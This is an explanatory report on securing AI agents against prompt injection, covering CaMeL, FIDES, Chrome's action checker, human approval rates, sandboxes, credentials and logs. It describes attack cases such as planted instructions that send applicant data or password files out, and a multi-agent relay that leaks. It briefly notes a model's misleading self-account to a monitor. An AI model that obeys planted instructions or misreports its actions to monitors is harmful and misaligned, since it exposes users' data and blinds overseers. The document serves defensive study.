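1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, extract a document name and an address, fetch the document, send it.
2. The quarantined model reads the notes when the program calls for it, and returns the name and the address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from the value inherits the tags.
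4. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against fixed rules. If the address came from the notes and isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter stops and asks.

A planted sentence can still make the quarantined model return a wrong answer in step 2. But it can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before the notes were opened, and it can't make the interpreter ignore a rule. This design is fairly close to the separate control channel that fixed the telephone network.

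The interpreter can still have flaws. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's tags can miss information that a program reveals by not doing something. Suppose a program assumes that a customer is rich and changes this to "not rich" only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the value, which keeps its "public" tag even though it reveals something about the secret balance. An attacker who can't write the program would find this hard to exploit. Garby and colleagues also built a system in which a computer-checked proof rules out that class of error.

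### The cost in completed tasks

The privileged model has to plan without seeing the notes, so it needs their format in advance and can't change the plan based on what they contain. The rules also forbid some of the plans it would otherwise make. Independent researchers have measured how many fewer tasks agents complete under these restrictions, mostly on AgentDojo's simulated tools.

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in that test. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks without the rules and then with them, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) did the same for 21 Slack tasks with four recent models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules on the same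 agent, one from Microsoft's FIDES design and one based on where each piece of data came from.

| Rules and tasks | Completed without the rules | Completed with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking | 67–71% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, Slack | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| FIDES rules, Slack, travel and office work | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| Data-origin rules, the same work | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The last two rows show that much of the loss in completed tasks depends on how the rules are written. Garby and colleagues' system lets the privileged model declare in advance that a particular use of outside data is acceptable. It completed 65 to 75 per cent of the banking tasks with its rules always on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The 83.7 per cent figure is for an agent with a simpler defence, which limits it to the tools that a request seems to need.

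Both failures came from the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it listed, but an attacker had replaced the file. No technique of this kind can fix that, because the agent did what the user asked with the data it was told to use. An assistant that pays invoices has the same problem, since a forged invoice needs no hidden command. The company still has to check the supplier's bank account and the purchase order, as it would if a clerk paid the invoices.

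Much of CaMeL's protection comes from the separation alone. In the banking rerun, 5 of about 620 attacks succeeded with CaMeL's rules off, and none did with them on. The rules matter more than this small difference suggests, because AgentDojo's attacks were written in advance and most try to make the agent use a tool that the task doesn't need, which the separation prevents anyway. An attacker who knew the design would try to change the values passed to the tools, as with Bob's address.

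More capable models are better at planning without seeing the data, so they lose less from that restriction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL without its data rules. CaMeL cut completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The Slack results suggest that capability helps little once the data rules are on, because better planning doesn't make a forbidden action allowed. Claude Opus 4.8 completed six of the 21 Slack tasks and Sonnet 5 completed four.

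### Splitting the work among agents

Some companies divide work among several agents, each with few permissions, and a coordinating agent that calls on them. This can undo each agent's protection, even though it looks like least privilege. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from three agents that each ran CaMeL without data rules. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside email address.

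The first two agents to handle the planted line correctly treated it as data. The coordinator then included the summary, with the planted line still in it, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated requests from the coordinator as trusted instructions, so it sent the email. The remedy is to give agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner never sees. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with each agent protected separately, and never with the two channels. Adding the second channel reduced task completion by another 3.2 percentage points in the maintenance test.

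Older models account for much of those averages. Without protection, 36 per cent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, compared with 1.5 per cent against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect which attacks the benchmark includes.

### What products use by late 2026

FIDES appears to be the closest thing to CaMeL that developers can install. In May 2026, Microsoft added it to its toolkit for building agents, with an experimental label. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. One report contains a planted instruction to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. FIDES marks the report as untrusted and the password file as private. If the model is fooled, it can open the file, but FIDES then blocks the tool that posts public comments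 because the file is private. By default, FIDES also hides the report's text from the main model and gives it to a second model that has no tools.

Microsoft acknowledges two limitations in FIDES. If a developer forgets to label a source, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Once untrusted text enters a session, FIDES treats the whole session as untrusted unless someone removes the text, so the agent may have to ask for permission often.

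Google has put part of the idea into the Chrome browser. Its planning model still reads web pages, but a second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. Google says the design was partly inspired by the two-model pattern and CaMeL. According to 9to5Google, the checking model sees only a description of the action and none of the untrusted page, and the browser also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. Because the checker is a model rather than a set of fixed rules, it can make mistakes that CaMeL's interpreter wouldn't. But nobody has to write rules for every tool, which probably explains why this design reached an ordinary browser first.

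### Asking a person

CaMeL, FIDES and the Rule of Two all rely on a person when a job doesn't fit the rules. Human approval can let agents complete more tasks. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the rules lowered the task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every doubtful action, but by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the legitimate ones. No attack got data out, even though the test assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model. Unlike the simulated person, however, a real reviewer can get tired and make mistakes.

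Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A model used as an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

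Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had little to lose. People may be more careful with their own files. Still, the gap is large, and Anthropic's usage data are consistent with it. Users approve 97 per cent of the agent's individual requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the checks turned off, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may be wrong more often. Either way, asking once about a plan leaves a person with fewer decisions to make.

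Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests, but points out that it still misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands. He is more worried about planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks, ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models with the check on. Without permission checks or other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the check. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He suggests an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, innocently named package that steals data, and he doesn't see how a check could recognise it.

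Human approval is most useful when requests are rare and the person can see what they are approving. For the mail assistant, ordinary software should display the real recipient and attachments, because a hijacked assistant that writes the description itself can describe the theft as a routine reply. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives the example of Gemini asking before it deletes calendar events and showing the user exactly which ones it will delete.

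### Sandboxes, credentials and logs

A sandbox limits what an agent that runs code can reach. According to the security company Sophos, some agent products leave it off by default. The documentation for one of them, OpenClaw, includes a warning that its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", and the escapes of July 2026 support this warning. A sandbox also doesn't stop stolen files from leaving through the mail assistant's mail tool, because the company has permitted that route.

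Credentials, the passwords and keys that an agent uses to reach other systems, need separate limits. If a key expires after 15 minutes instead of 90 days, it will probably be useless by the time a thief tries it. A hijacked agent can still misuse the key during its own session, so the key should also give access to very little. Willison advises that any key a coding agent can read should belong to a test account with a strict spending limit. It is better still to hide the key from the agent. Sophos describes a tool called nono that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory and blocks sensitive files in a way the model can't override.

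Logs don't prevent the first hijack, but they can help a company stop repeated hijacks sooner. At one hijack a month, a company that takes six months to notice loses six times as much as one that notices straight away. For each action, the log should record which messages the assistant had read, which files it opened, where it sent anything and who approved the action. These details should come from the tools themselves, because a model's own account can mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's did. FIDES keeps such a log, with the labels and the decision for every call.

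### The mail assistant again

We can compare the remedies using the original assistant, with 200 hostile messages, one hijack a month and $20,000 per theft. We assume it does 500 jobs a month, of which 300 end with an answer to the employee, 150 with an email to a known address and 50 with an email to a new one. A theft requires an email to a new address. Again, the numbers are illustrative, except for two borrowed rates. The first reviewer catches the same share of thefts as Anthropic's testers did, and the strict rules prevent the same share of tasks as CaMeL's did in banking.

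| Arrangement | Thefts a month | Expected loss | Jobs done without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, searches and sends freely | 1 | $20,000 | 500 |
| Can't send, and every other way out is closed | 0 | $0 | 300 |
| Person approves every email and catches 14% of thefts | 0.86 | $17,200 | 300 |
| Person approves only new addresses and catches 60% | 0.4 | $8,000 | 450 |
| Split into planner and reader, with strict rules | Close to 0 | Close to $0 | About 270 |

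Approving every email is the worst choice, because it interrupts the employee 200 times a month and stops about one theft in seven. Approving only the 50 emails to new addresses is much less tiring. The 60 per cent catch rate is a guess, though, and if the employee still caught only 14 per cent, the loss would be the same as before. This also fails if the attacker uses an address already in the address book, perhaps through a supplier's stolen account.

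Removing the ability to send does slightly better here than splitting the assistant under strict rules, and it is far simpler. Splitting becomes attractive with better rules. If those rules lowered task completion by only the 13.9 points that *Bounded Agents* measured, the assistant would finish about 430 jobs with almost no thefts. Writing and maintaining such rules probably isn't worthwhile for a company with one small mailbox, but a software supplier could do it once for thousands of customers.

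The zeros in the table refer only to stolen files. An assistant that can't send anything can still mislead its user. If a planted instruction makes it report that a supplier has changed bank accounts, the user may pay the thief.

### What each view advises

People who expect capability to add security work would tell the company to decide on upgrades and new permissions separately. The company could deploy the better model immediately with the old permissions, but would add each new one, such as inbox access or the power to make payments, only if the benefit justified the added risk. They would also advise against buying a general assistant where a narrow one will do. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers that makes a similar recommendation, favoring designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving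 arbitrary tasks.

People who think AI will make security easier would use more AI for defense. It could write the detailed permissions that nobody has time for, review each action and read the logs. The comparison between Anthropic's testers and its automated check is good evidence for this, at least where the alternative is a tired person clicking "yes". But the reviewing model shouldn't be able to grant itself new permissions.

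If attackers gain first, as the third view holds, the company should be strict now and expect to relax later. That is sound advice for software flaws, which may become scarce. But attackers can always plant more instructions, so time alone won't make it safe to give the assistant more access.

All three views support narrow permissions, records of what the agent did, and caps on the most costly actions. They differ over when a company could loosen its limits:

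| Limit | Evidence that would justify loosening it |
|---|---|
| A person approves routine actions | An automated check catches more than people do, in tests that its seller didn't run |
| No sending to new addresses | New attacks, designed against this assistant, keep failing at every point where outside text comes in |
| Strict rules on mixing mail and files | Better rules allow the work and still stop thefts when testers control the model's output |
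| Caps on payments | Reliable checks of suppliers and orders, since resistance to planted commands won't stop a forged invoice |
| Expiring credentials and logs | None needed, because they cost the agent hardly any completed tasks |

Testing alone can't justify giving an agent every kind of access. Suppose a company's agent reads 1,000 hostile messages a month and the company will accept one hijack in ten years. The model could then fail on no more than one in 120,000 messages. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would need to run about 360,000 independent attacks without a single success. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios. If a hijack would be ruinous, the company can get enough assurance only from limits that hold even when the model fails. But if a hijack would cost a few hundred dollars, testing a few thousand well-designed attacks may be enough, and the company can grant permissions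 one at a time, checking the logs before it grants the next.
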